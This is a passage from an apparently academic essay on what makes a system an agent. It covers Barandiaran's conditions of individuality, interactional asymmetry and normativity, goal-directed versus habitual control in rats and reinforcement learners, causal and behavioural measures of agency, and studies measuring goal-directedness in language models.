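Each state changes in a way that depends on both, so these equations are symmetrical. Q stands for the conditions under which the two interact, such as solid ground under the diver's feet. The asymmetry comes from a third equation:

Δp = H(S), during an interval T,

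where p is some part of Q. The diver's muscles push her off the edge, and this changes her situation from standing on rock to falling freely. She need do nothing more on the way down. The bird changes the angle of its wings and so changes how the wind carries it. A crumbling cliff edge could also send someone into free fall, so the authors add that an agent makes such changes systematically and repeatedly, while its environment typically does not.

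They concede a weakness in this account. The modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition of the interaction or as another variable in it, and if everything in Q became a variable, the equations would be symmetrical again. They think some conditions, such as the diver's position at the edge of the cliff, cannot easily be treated as variables, but they would like a more principled criterion. Until there is one, an observer's choice still partly determines what counts as the source of an action.

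### Having standards of one's own

The tremor of Parkinson's disease meets the first two conditions. The patient is an individual, and the movement comes from her own body. Barandiaran and colleagues say it is not an action, because it does not respond to any norm of hers. A norm in their sense is something a system can fail to meet, such as a cell's need to keep its salt concentration within safe limits. The law of gravity is not a norm for a planet, because the planet cannot fail to obey it. An engineer who thinks a robot took a poor route through a maze is applying the engineer's own norm.

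A system's norms can also be satisfied by someone else's action. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's temperature stays where it needs to be, but the mother is the one acting. The authors' verdicts on five cases show how the conditions combine:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | no |
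| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides it towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In *Situated Agency*, McGann builds on this definition but denies that norms have to lie inside the individual. Whether a tailor's cut is good depends on the standards of her trade, the properties of the cloth, and what people will be wearing in a few months. Barandiaran and colleagues do allow a norm to come from society, provided that the individual takes it on and that success or failure has some effect on the individual. On their account, the traveller's instruction to book a direct flight to Lisbon can't be ruled out as a norm for the software just because it came from her. It also matters whether failing to carry it out would make any difference to the software.

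### A protocell and a bacterium, step by step

*Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) compares the ways things last to explain where such norms come from. A rock lasts without doing anything, because physical forces hold it together. A convection cell, a rolling current in a heated layer of liquid, lasts only while heat flows through it. The current helps keep the molecules moving in the same pattern, so it maintains itself in a rudimentary way, but it can do nothing to survive if the heat stops. Its molecules also all contribute in the same way, so no part has its own function. Chemical reactions allow more organisation, because molecules of different shapes do different things.

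His main example is a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell, with three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food from outside, W is waste, and M is a molecule that forms membranes. In one round, a molecule of A and a molecule of F become two molecules of A, one of W and one of M. The extra A can replace molecules that decay, or help the protocell to grow. The M molecules assemble into a membrane, so the protocell produces its own boundary. The membrane would decay without the reactions, and it keeps them going by stopping A, B and C from drifting apart.

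The protocell also has norms, which follow from the rates of these processes. B has to produce M quickly enough to replace the membrane molecules that decay. The membrane has to let in F quickly enough to supply the reactions but slowly enough to keep the protocell from bursting. Nobody needs to set these limits, because a protocell that goes outside them ceases to exist.

A protocell like this could still be passive. It becomes a source of activity when it regulates what crosses its membrane. For example, water tends to flow into a cell that contains a high concentration of dissolved substances, and too much water will burst it. The cell can limit the inflow by pumping out ions (electrically charged atoms or molecules) against the direction in which they would drift. "Defining Agency" (2009) treats such pumping as one of the simplest examples of interactional asymmetry. Passive osmosis is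 different, even when it helps the cell, because the cell's organisation does not control it.

A swimming bacterium regulates its exchanges by moving:

1. Receptors on its surface register the amount of sugar around it.
2. Chemical signals inside it compare this amount with the amount a few seconds earlier.
3. If the amount is rising, the flagella change their direction of rotation less often, and the bacterium keeps swimming the same way. If it is falling, they change more often, and the bacterium tumbles and sets off in a new direction.
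4. On average, this takes the bacterium to places with more sugar, and it absorbs more.
5. Its metabolism turns the sugar into energy for swimming and material for new receptors, flagella and membrane.

The last step supplies the parts that carry out the other steps, so swimming helps to sustain the bacterium. It does this without a map. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, the bacterium registers only an intensity that rises and falls, and has no access to its own movement through space.

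Their full definition generalises from such cases. A system is an agent with respect to a particular exchange with its environment if and only if:

- it is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would tend to run down in isolation;
- the network needs certain conditions that depend on its environment;
- the system alters the constraints on the exchange in a way that helps to maintain some of its own processes.

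Ordinary bacteria fit this account less neatly than the five steps suggest. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food, because its receptors respond to them whether or not its metabolism benefits. This may be why the paper's table specifies a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. According to a footnote, a component that regulates by a fixed rule, regardless of the state of the whole, acts on the agent like a constraint from outside. On a strict reading, this would disqualify much of what *E. coli* does, and human reflexes too, though the paper leaves the status of reflexes open.

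### Robots and self-sustaining habits

In "Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems" (2005), Alvaro Moreno and Arantza Etxeberria compared organisms with machines by looking at the link between acting and self-construction. They argued that in the simplest organisms the two are aspects of one organisation, because a bacterium senses and moves by the same kinds of chemical process that build its parts. In larger animals that depend on movement, a nervous system controls behaviour and works partly independently of metabolism, although metabolism still builds and feeds it. A typical robot has a counterpart to the nervous system but none to metabolism.

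Barandiaran and colleagues think that being able to move around an arena is not enough to make the Khepera, a wheeled research robot a few centimetres across, an agent. Its casing holds its parts together and its designers judge its performance, but neither gives it a boundary or norms of its own. The condition it comes closest to meeting is asymmetry, since turning its wheels changes how it meets the walls. Still, hitting a wall is a failure only by the designers' standard. Ball similarly calls a programmed robot's agency "pseudo-agency", because the designer imposes the goal.

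The 2009 definition doesn't limit agency to living things, because it refers to processes without specifying chemical ones. The 2009 paper suggests that habits could also form a self-sustaining network. Someone who walks to work every day strengthens her tendency to walk, and the tendency fades if she drives for long enough. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes a person as a mesh of habits that maintains its identity through what she does. On this view, a philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right is following a norm that comes from being a philosopher, since her metabolism doesn't depend on how the sentence turns out.

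Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran built a computational model of such habits in 2014. A simulated robot moves about while its program stores markers. Each marker records a combination of sensor readings and motor activity, and how they were changing. When the readings and activity come close to that combination again, the marker pushes the motors to repeat the change. Markers weaken with time and grow stronger when the robot returns to their combinations, so a pattern of movement lasts only as long as it keeps bringing the robot back to the same ones. The pattern also depends on the surroundings, since a habit of moving back and forth in front of a light can't continue unless the light produces the right readings.

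Some of these patterns arguably count as individuals under the definition, because they maintain themselves and can adapt to changes in their surroundings in ways that help them last. But then the agent in the simulation is the habit and not the robot, whose simulated body would last whether or not it moved. The same difficulty arises for people. A smoking habit sustains itself and harms the smoker, but most of us would say that the smoker, not the habit, acts when she lights a cigarette. The proposal is more plausible for a whole network of habits than for a single one, though it is hard to say how integrated the network must be to count as one individual.

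### The verdict on language models

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. They conclude that language models fail individuality and normativity and only partly meet interactional asymmetry. They grant that it is hard to deny that these systems are agents under theories that define the mind by information processing. Their own conclusion depends on an embodied theory, in which agency requires a self-maintaining organisation.

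A language model fails the condition of individuality because it does not produce or maintain itself, and people and machines outside it do both. It is also unclear what the individual would be. It could be the text the model is processing, the fixed set of operations applied to that text, or the hardware, which runs in the same way whatever it computes.

A language model fails the normativity condition because it has nothing at stake in what it writes. Developers choose the error measure that guides its training. Barandiaran and Almendros call its output "purpose-structured", because the model learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and "purpose-bounded", because further training keeps the output within limits that people find acceptable. Natural selection shaped the bacterium much as developers shaped the model, so one might object that an outside origin cannot be decisive.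 Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that sugar is good for a bacterium because of how the bacterium is organised now, whatever happened to its ancestors. A model in use has no equivalent, since a wrong answer leaves its parameters unchanged. Wrong answers do change the parameters during training, but even then the model's own activity does not depend on answering correctly.

As for asymmetry, the model runs only when prompted and responds by fixed operations. However, its output becomes part of its later input, so it alters some conditions of its own later activity.

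Developers can strengthen this asymmetry with five kinds of addition, all of which the software that books the flight to Lisbon might use:

- Memory: the program stores summaries of earlier steps and shows them to the model later. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.
- Planning: the model writes out the steps before it takes them, or drafts several plans and compares them.
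- Self-evaluation: the program asks the model to look for mistakes in its output and correct them.
- Tools: a browser or a payment form determines what the model can find out and what it can change.
- Other models: several models divide the work and check one another's results.

A program that writes a plan and returns to it an hour later has changed the conditions of its own activity, somewhat as the diver did when she jumped. But none of these additions gives the program a boundary that it maintains, or makes its continuation depend on finding a flight, so Barandiaran and Almendros still deny that it is an agent.

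Their technical account is based on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Language models still typically produce text one token at a time, with parameters that stay fixed during use, but the claim that they have no internal state needs qualifying. The software keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens, though these are not an independent memory because it could recompute them from the text. Some newer designs, such as AI21's Jamba (2024), also include layers that carry a running state from one token to the next.

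"Reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, often correct their own mistakes without being asked, as DeepSeek reported of its R1 model in January 2025, so the claim that models never notice a mistake unless someone asks is out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros also wrote that models scored far below humans on tests of agent-like tasks, and mentioned ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that were hard for models but easy for people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best model score below 1% at the test's release in March 2026, but scores rose steeply over the following months. It is now much harder to doubt that such systems can at least behave *as if* they were agents, a question Barandiaran and Almendros left open.

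None of this affects individuality. Self-correction is relevant to normativity, because a model that finds an error in its working and starts again is regulating its activity by some standard. To deny that the standard is the model's own, one has to rely on the requirement that an agent maintain itself.

### Whether an agent could be indifferent to its survival

Suppose a robot explores caves on another planet. It chooses its routes, revises its map and finds ways around rockfalls. When its battery runs low, it keeps taking measurements until the power runs out, because the measurements matter more to the mission than the robot. It seems natural to describe this robot as an agent indifferent to its own survival. If that description makes sense, self-maintenance is not part of what agency is. Self-maintenance may still explain how agency arose, since organisms that neglected themselves would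 have left few descendants. Similarly, feathers probably evolved for warmth before any animal used them to fly, though keeping warm is not part of what flying is.

Living things raise the same problem. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies from it. Ball describes a 1950s film in which a neutrophil, a type of white blood cell, chases a bacterium among red blood cells, then catches and eats it. Neutrophils are short-lived, and many die after eating bacteria, so the chase helps to maintain the body more than the cell.

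Defenders of the definition can say that the colony acts when the bee stings, and that the body acts when the neutrophil hunts. But then the same bee is an agent when it feeds itself and not when it stings. They can instead require only that an agent be a self-maintaining system, without requiring every action to serve that end. This is more plausible, and it covers people who knowingly risk their lives, but it departs from the 2009 definition, which assesses agency for one exchange with the environment at a time.

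A third answer appeals to self-sustaining habits. On this view, someone who dies for a cause gives up her metabolism but preserves the person she takes herself to be. But this makes the requirement very easy to meet. Anything that steadily pursues a goal maintains that pursuit, so the cave robot would maintain itself too. To exclude the robot, one would have to add that the pattern must fade if the system stops acting on it, as a habit would and a stored program would not. It is hard to see why a goal should belong to a system only if the system is in danger of losing it.

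The best argument for self-maintenance is that without it, nothing seems to make a goal the system's own. If the mission's planners decide they want photographs instead of measurements, the robot behaviour that was a success yesterday is a failure today, although nothing about the robot has changed. But no one's change of mind can make sugar useless to the bacterium. Jonas said that for a living thing, existing is already a goal, because it has to keep doing something to exist at all. This explains how a standard can apply to a system without anyone setting it, which most definitions of agency don't address.

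The protocell's organisation implies that it needs food to continue, but not that continuing is *good* for it. A convection cell needs heat to continue, and few people would say that heat is good for it. Barandiaran can point out that the protocell, unlike a convection cell, has parts with different functions and regulates its exchanges. These differences make it clearer what would count as a breakdown, but they do not explain why a breakdown is bad for the protocell itself.

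The other gap concerns the robot. If the planners change their minds without telling it, the robot will go on measuring and correcting for anything that interferes. Their new opinion does not change which standard governs its behaviour. The robot's goal is its own in the sense that the goal controls what the robot does from inside. In another sense, a goal is a system's own only if the system has something to gain or lose. Self-maintenance could plausibly explain this second kind of ownership, but an account of agency needs it only if agency requires a stake in the outcome.

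### A machine that guards its power supply

Many robot vacuum cleaners return to their docks when their batteries run low. The battery powers the motors and processor, which bring the cleaner to the dock, where the battery recharges. These processes depend on one another, so the cleaner comes closer to meeting the definition than a robot that only avoids walls.

The cleaner still differs from a bacterium. A starved bacterium eventually breaks down, but the cleaner's parts remain intact when its battery runs flat, and someone can recharge it months later. This difference is not absolute, because tardigrades, microscopic animals that often live in moss, can dry out, almost stop their metabolism for years, and then revive. But a tardigrade built the structures that survive the drying, whereas a factory built the cleaner.

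Other reasons for excluding the cleaner are weaker. It may return to the dock by a fixed rule, such as "go back at 15%", regardless of the rest of its condition, but *E. coli* responds to some chemicals in much the same way. Barandiaran doesn't use robots as a starting point, partly because they need humans to design and maintain them. But kittens also need others to keep them alive, and the 2009 paper allows for agents that depend on a community to develop and survive.

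The cleaner falls short mainly because it cannot produce or repair itself. It maintains one condition of its operation, its power supply, but its wheels, sensors and circuits still wear out. A machine that also gathered materials, made its own replacement parts and adjusted its behaviour to the repairs it needed would have a strong claim to meet the definition, even if it were made of metal.

Software is a harder case. Suppose a program sells its services online and uses the income to rent the servers on which it runs. If it stops earning, the hosting company shuts it down. When its balance is low, it takes better-paid work. Its processes support one another and would stop without the income, and it keeps them running by adjusting its dealings with customers. This seems to satisfy the wording of the definition, even if the program relies on a language model that it did not build and cannot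 repair. Moreno might disagree. Ball reports that he denies agency to viruses because they lack autonomy, and a program that depends on others for its most complicated part seems similar.

If a program that pays for its own servers qualifies as an agent on this view, an exact copy whose owner pays for them does not. Suppose both programs book flights to Lisbon, searching the same sites and recovering from the same errors. A traveller who wanted to know whether the software had acted would surely not start by asking who pays for its servers. She might ask that if she wanted to know whether a failed booking could be bad for the software itself.

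## Agents as things controlled by their goals

A robot that measures caves until its battery dies gains nothing from the measurements, but its goal still controls which way it turns. This kind of control is hard to recognise from outside because many things reliably produce a result without aiming at it. For example, a rat may press a lever because it expects food, or only because pressing has been rewarded before, and the behaviour looks the same in both cases.

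Psychologists distinguish goal-directed control from habitual control. Under goal-directed control, an animal chooses an action by combining what it expects the action to bring about with how much that outcome is now worth. Under habitual control, it relies on a stored value of the action itself, without considering the outcome. Dung considers even bacteria minimally goal-directed, but reserves high degrees of goal-directedness for systems with goal-directed control.

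Suppose lever A always yields sugar, worth 10 to the rat, and lever B always yields grain, worth 6. A goal-directed chooser works out the value of each action *a*:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × v(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability that the action brings about that outcome, and v(o) is what the outcome is worth now. This gives 10 for A and 6 for B, so it presses A. If the worth of sugar falls to 0, V(A) falls to 0 as well, and the chooser switches to B at once.

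A habitual chooser stores only the numbers Q(A) = 10 and Q(B) = 6. Nothing in them refers to sugar or grain, so a change in the worth of sugar leaves them as they were, and it goes on pressing A. Each press then corrects the stored value by a fraction α of the error:

Q(A) ← Q(A) + α(r − Q(A)),

where *r* is the worth of what it has just received. With α = 0.2 and r = 0, three presses take Q(A) from 10 to 8, then 6.4, then 5.12. Only now is A worth less than B, so the habitual chooser wastes three presses before it switches.

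### Spoiling a rat's food

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. Their rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and received a second kind for free in the same chamber. The experimenters made one food unattractive by giving the rats an injection that caused nausea after they had eaten it. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food. The experimenters then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced food. Rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

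If the test had delivered pellets, a rat could have pressed out of habit, tasted the food, and learned to stop. Without pellets, the habitual chooser receives r = 0 from lever A whether or not anyone has spoiled the sugar, so its pressing should decline equally fast in both groups. The difference between the groups suggests that the rats had learned separately that pressing brought this food and that this food was now bad, and then combined the two. A general dislike of the chamber would not explain the difference, because both foods came in the same place.

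Adams reported the next year that the amount of training mattered. Rats that had earned 100 pellets responded to the loss of value, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Habits have proved harder to induce in people, and Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018. But habits do appear in everyday life, as when a woman sets out for the shops on a Saturday and finds herself driving to work. She is still an agent, so if agency requires goal-directed control, an agent must need only the capacity for it and need not use it in every action.

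### Planning machines and acting for reasons

Reinforcement learning contains a similar distinction. A model-free system learns how much reward each action tends to earn in each situation, much as the habitual chooser does. A model-based system learns or is given a model of its surroundings, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, and it also represents the value of those states. Dung matches habitual and goal-directed control with particular forms of these two methods. The match is limited to particular forms because some model-based systems use their model only in training, to produce a policy that they later apply without using the model. Such a system would fail the devaluation test even though it planned during training.

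AlphaZero falls in between. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations using the rules of chess, but it cannot follow most of them to the end of the game. Where the search stops, a trained network estimates the chance of winning from that position. Suppose someone changed the rules so that a player who delivers checkmate loses. The search would detect a losing checkmate one move away and avoid it. But the network would still give high scores to positions that used to lead to victory, so the program would keep steering towards attacks that no longer helped it win until someone retrained the network.

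Patrick Butlin argued in "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2023) that some model-based systems act for reasons. Such a system represents the results its actions would have and how valuable they are, and it chooses on that basis. In the lever example, the fact that B yields grain counts in favour of pressing B, given the system's goal. A system that represents this fact and presses B because of it is therefore responding to a reason.

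Dung objects that this amounts to goal-directed control, which his account already includes under another heading. He thinks that acting for reasons may also require being able to reflect on those reasons and endorse or reject them. Otherwise, a calculation in someone's motor system that she can neither notice nor reflect on might count as intentional action. The dispute is partly about words, since Butlin grants that many philosophers require more. The motor example shows that a calculation inside a system need not belong to the system as a whole. But the example is weaker against a small planning program, because the calculation controls everything the program does and there is no larger subject it could be hidden from.

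### Dretske on learning

Fred Dretske had earlier proposed a different test in "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999). He held that behaviour is a system's own only if what the system has learned explains it. For example, a bird that eats a monarch butterfly and becomes ill afterwards avoids anything with the same markings. Some state in its brain indicates the markings, and that state now makes the bird avoid them because of what it indicated when the bird fell ill. The state's meaning, as well as its physical effect, helps to explain what the bird does.

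An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools and closes a circuit. The bending indicates cold, but the strip controls the heating because an engineer knew this and wired it accordingly. The thermostat fails the test because this explanation depends on the engineer's knowledge. A chess program trained by reinforcement learning does better. Suppose a pattern of activity in its network starts to appear when a king is exposed, and training connects this pattern to defensive moves because games with an exposed king tended to end in defeat. The pattern now influences the program's moves because of what it indicated in the program's own games. If a programmer had written the rule "protect the king", the explanation would depend on the programmer instead.

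Developers also chose the reward used in training, but evolution similarly determined which foods would make the bird ill. The spider is a harder case because it never learned to spin its web. On Dretske's view, the spinning is therefore not fully its own, however well it adapts the web to the gap between two branches. Dung concludes from the same idea only that unlearned behaviour reduces a system's autonomy, because whatever designed the system still controls much of what it does.

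The test also makes agency depend on a system's past. If an engineer copies the trained chess program onto a second computer, the copy plays exactly as the original does, though it has never played a game. One can say that the copy inherits the original's history. But a program that matched the original by coincidence would inherit no history, and on Dretske's view its moves would not be its own. Dretske thus partly departs from most point notions, which explain agency by how a system is organised now.

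### What a system would do if the world changed

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions had different effects. The definition concerns what a system would do rather than how it came to behave as it does. Changing the effect of an action is an example of an intervention, in which an experimenter changes one part of a situation without directly changing the rest. The system must have some way to find out about the intervention before it settles on a policy, because it cannot adapt to a change it cannot detect.

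Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It tries to go left or right, but there is ice on the ground. It ends up where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese when it does not slip and the cheese is on the right, or when it slips and the cheese is on the left:

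0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30. Changing either p or q can reverse the better choice:

| Situation | Chance of cheese if it tries right | Chance of cheese if it tries left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| Ice usually reverses the move (p = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |

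A mouse that learns about these changes over repeated trials and switches sides meets the definition. Further interventions distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse stands, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese.

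The definition excludes things that produce a good result by accident. A rock of the right size may block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. The definition also excludes the thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would switch the cooler on in a cold room and leave it on while the room got colder. Designers who knew about the replacement would have built the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

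Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. If knights moved differently, a chess program trained under the new rules would play differently, but a program that had already been trained, with its parameters fixed, would play as before. On this view, the training process is an agent and the trained program usually is not. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever produced them. It is less helpful for deciding whether the finished program acts when it moves a piece. Dretske would count those moves as the program's own because it learned to make them, but under the causal definition the program is not an agent because it has stopped learning.

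A system can also meet the causal definition without goal-directed control. Kenton and colleagues look at behaviour after learning has settled, so a purely habitual learner qualifies as long as it eventually relearns. By this definition, the chooser that wastes three presses on lever A is an agent, and so is the one that switches at once.

Language-model agents are hard to classify. Suppose an airline changes its site so that the "hold" button buys the ticket, and posts a notice of the change on the page. The booking software reads the notice and stops pressing the button. Its behaviour at the payment page has changed, but the rule fixed by its parameters has not. Whether its policy has adapted depends on whether "policy" means the behaviour or the rule, as with the robot vacuum cleaner and its map. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes.

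### Agent or device

The causal definition calls for experiments, but sometimes an observer can only watch. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation for such cases. The observer compares two kinds of explanation of the same behaviour. A "device" explanation gives a rule from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best actions for reaching it. If the observer thinks both equally likely at first, then

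P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the behaviour under the agent explanations, averaged over the goals considered, and M_d is its probability under the device explanations, averaged in the same way.

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four balloons. A device could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move, while an agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

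| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation is about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. Even the clumsy route favours the agent explanation, because the balloon was hard to reach by reacting to walls. The random walk fits both explanations badly, but the calculation still gives a 92% probability of a device because it considers only these two explanations.

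Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is much easier to describe by its goal. Although it only reacts to the position on the board, a mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

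Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the method. When a system has very few options, as the mouse on the ice does, a goal cannot shorten the description of its behaviour much. The method is also based only on what a system actually does, so it may classify a rock that happens to behave perfectly as an agent.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. They begin with a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it meets the proposed goal. For every level of success that is possible, they take the policy that reaches this level while remaining as random as it can. This yields a range of predictions, from a bungling pursuer of the goal to a perfect one. The score of the actual policy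 π is

MEG_U(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(d) − log(1/n) ) ],

where MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". The sum runs over the system's decisions, π′(d) is the probability that one of these predictions gives to the decision *d* in the situation at hand, and *n* is the number of options. E is the average over what the system actually does, and the maximum picks out the best of the predictions.

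For example, a mouse might see whether the cheese is on its left or right and go towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. Using natural logarithms, the average log probability of the mouse's moves under this prediction is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A 50% prediction would give log 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

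A system cannot score above 0 for a goal that its decisions do not affect. The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In an experiment on a windy grid beside a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that perfect policies scored lower when the target area was larger, because success then gave less evidence of deliberate pursuit.

A thermostat counts as goal-directed more easily under MEG than under Orseau and colleagues' measure. One that always makes the right choice can score up to 0.69 for each decision, and the scores add up as it runs. MEG compares explaining behaviour by a goal with explaining it by chance, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with a simple mechanical rule. A high MEG score is good evidence that behaviour is not random, but it does not show that the system represents any goal.

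MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which outcomes one measures. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is fully goal-directed towards its own actions if the choice of goals is flexible enough. They therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would provide little information. The score also applies only to behaviour under the test conditions. Two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if one early difference takes them to different parts of the environment.

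### Measurements on language models

A system that fails a task may lack the ability or may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by defining goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities for a given goal. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is how well the model does, R₀ is how well random choices do, and R* is how well the model would do if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. If random pairs average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm and it is capable of 17 cm, its score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A weak model can score 1 if it does its best.

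They estimated R* by testing the parts of a task separately. In the tower task, the model could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. They first asked it only to find the height of one block, then used its typical errors to simulate the towers it should have built. Other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disruptions and irrelevant text. They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025.

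Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, the maximum block height. No model reached full goal-directedness on the tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall could have been chance. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

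Everitt and colleagues mention another possible explanation for the score. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing another goal rather than pursuing the given one half-heartedly. The definition is also broader than goal-directed control, since a well-practised habit could make full use of a system's abilities and score 1. The number of measurements can mislead too, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, which looks like persistence if one only counts.

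Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025, navigate to a goal square in grids whose walls and open squares were shown as text characters. The model saw the whole grid and reasoned in writing before each move. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

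Their tests with a key come close to a devaluation experiment. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and the key lay on one of them, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, the model was still drawn to the key after it stopped being useful, as the habitual chooser is still drawn to lever A.

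To study the model's picture of the grid, they trained a second, smaller network to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. It identified up to about 76% of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. They then checked whether the model's moves made sense on this blurred map:

| Grid | Best moves on the real grid | Best moves on the decoded map | Mistakes that the decoded map would justify |
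|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| All sizes, no inner walls | 100% | 94.6% | – |
| All sizes, densest walls | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The model may have pursued the goal sensibly but with a poor idea of where things were. Some of these matches must be luck, though, because often more than one of the four possible moves is best.

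The internal activity also carried some information about future moves. Just before the model began to reason, a decoder predicted its next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by guessing. After the model had reasoned, the decoder was better at predicting the next move but worse at predicting long sequences.

The evidence that the model uses this map is weak, since researchers can read a map from a model's activity even if the model does not use it. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of this activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model's position had moved. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer of the network at once, and only at certain places in the text. Changing a single layer at the points from which they had read the map had no effect. They describe these experiments as preliminary and leave open whether the map affects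 the model's choices. The study also covers only one model and one simple task, and both this model and those of 2025 are well behind the leading systems of late 2026.

### A table that copies a planner

Suppose an engineer records which lever a planner chooses for every combination of the value of sugar and the value of grain, each rated as a whole number from 0 to 10. She then builds a machine that looks up the two values in this table of 121 entries and presses the lever listed there. The machine switches levers as soon as sugar loses its value, so it passes the devaluation test as well as the planner does, but it never works out what pressing a lever will bring about.

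Ned Block made the general argument in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a limited length and replies by looking up what comes next. It would converse as well as an intelligent person, but Block thought that all the intelligence belonged to the programmers who compiled the list. If he is right, behaviour alone cannot prove how a system is organised inside. The measures of Orseau and MacDermott and their colleagues depend only on behaviour, so they give the same score to a planner and to a system that imitates it perfectly.

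In practice, behaviour can still be strong evidence, because tables grow so quickly. A device in Orseau's grid is a small table with 24 entries, one for each combination of six kinds of square and four last moves. To copy a planner that uses its whole history, a table needs an entry for every possible history. With 24 combinations of square and move at each step, there are about 6 × 10¹³ histories of ten steps and about 4 × 10²⁷ of twenty. No physical machine could store such a table for a long task. A system that handles many new situations must therefore use some shorter method, though not necessarily one that represents outcomes and their worth.

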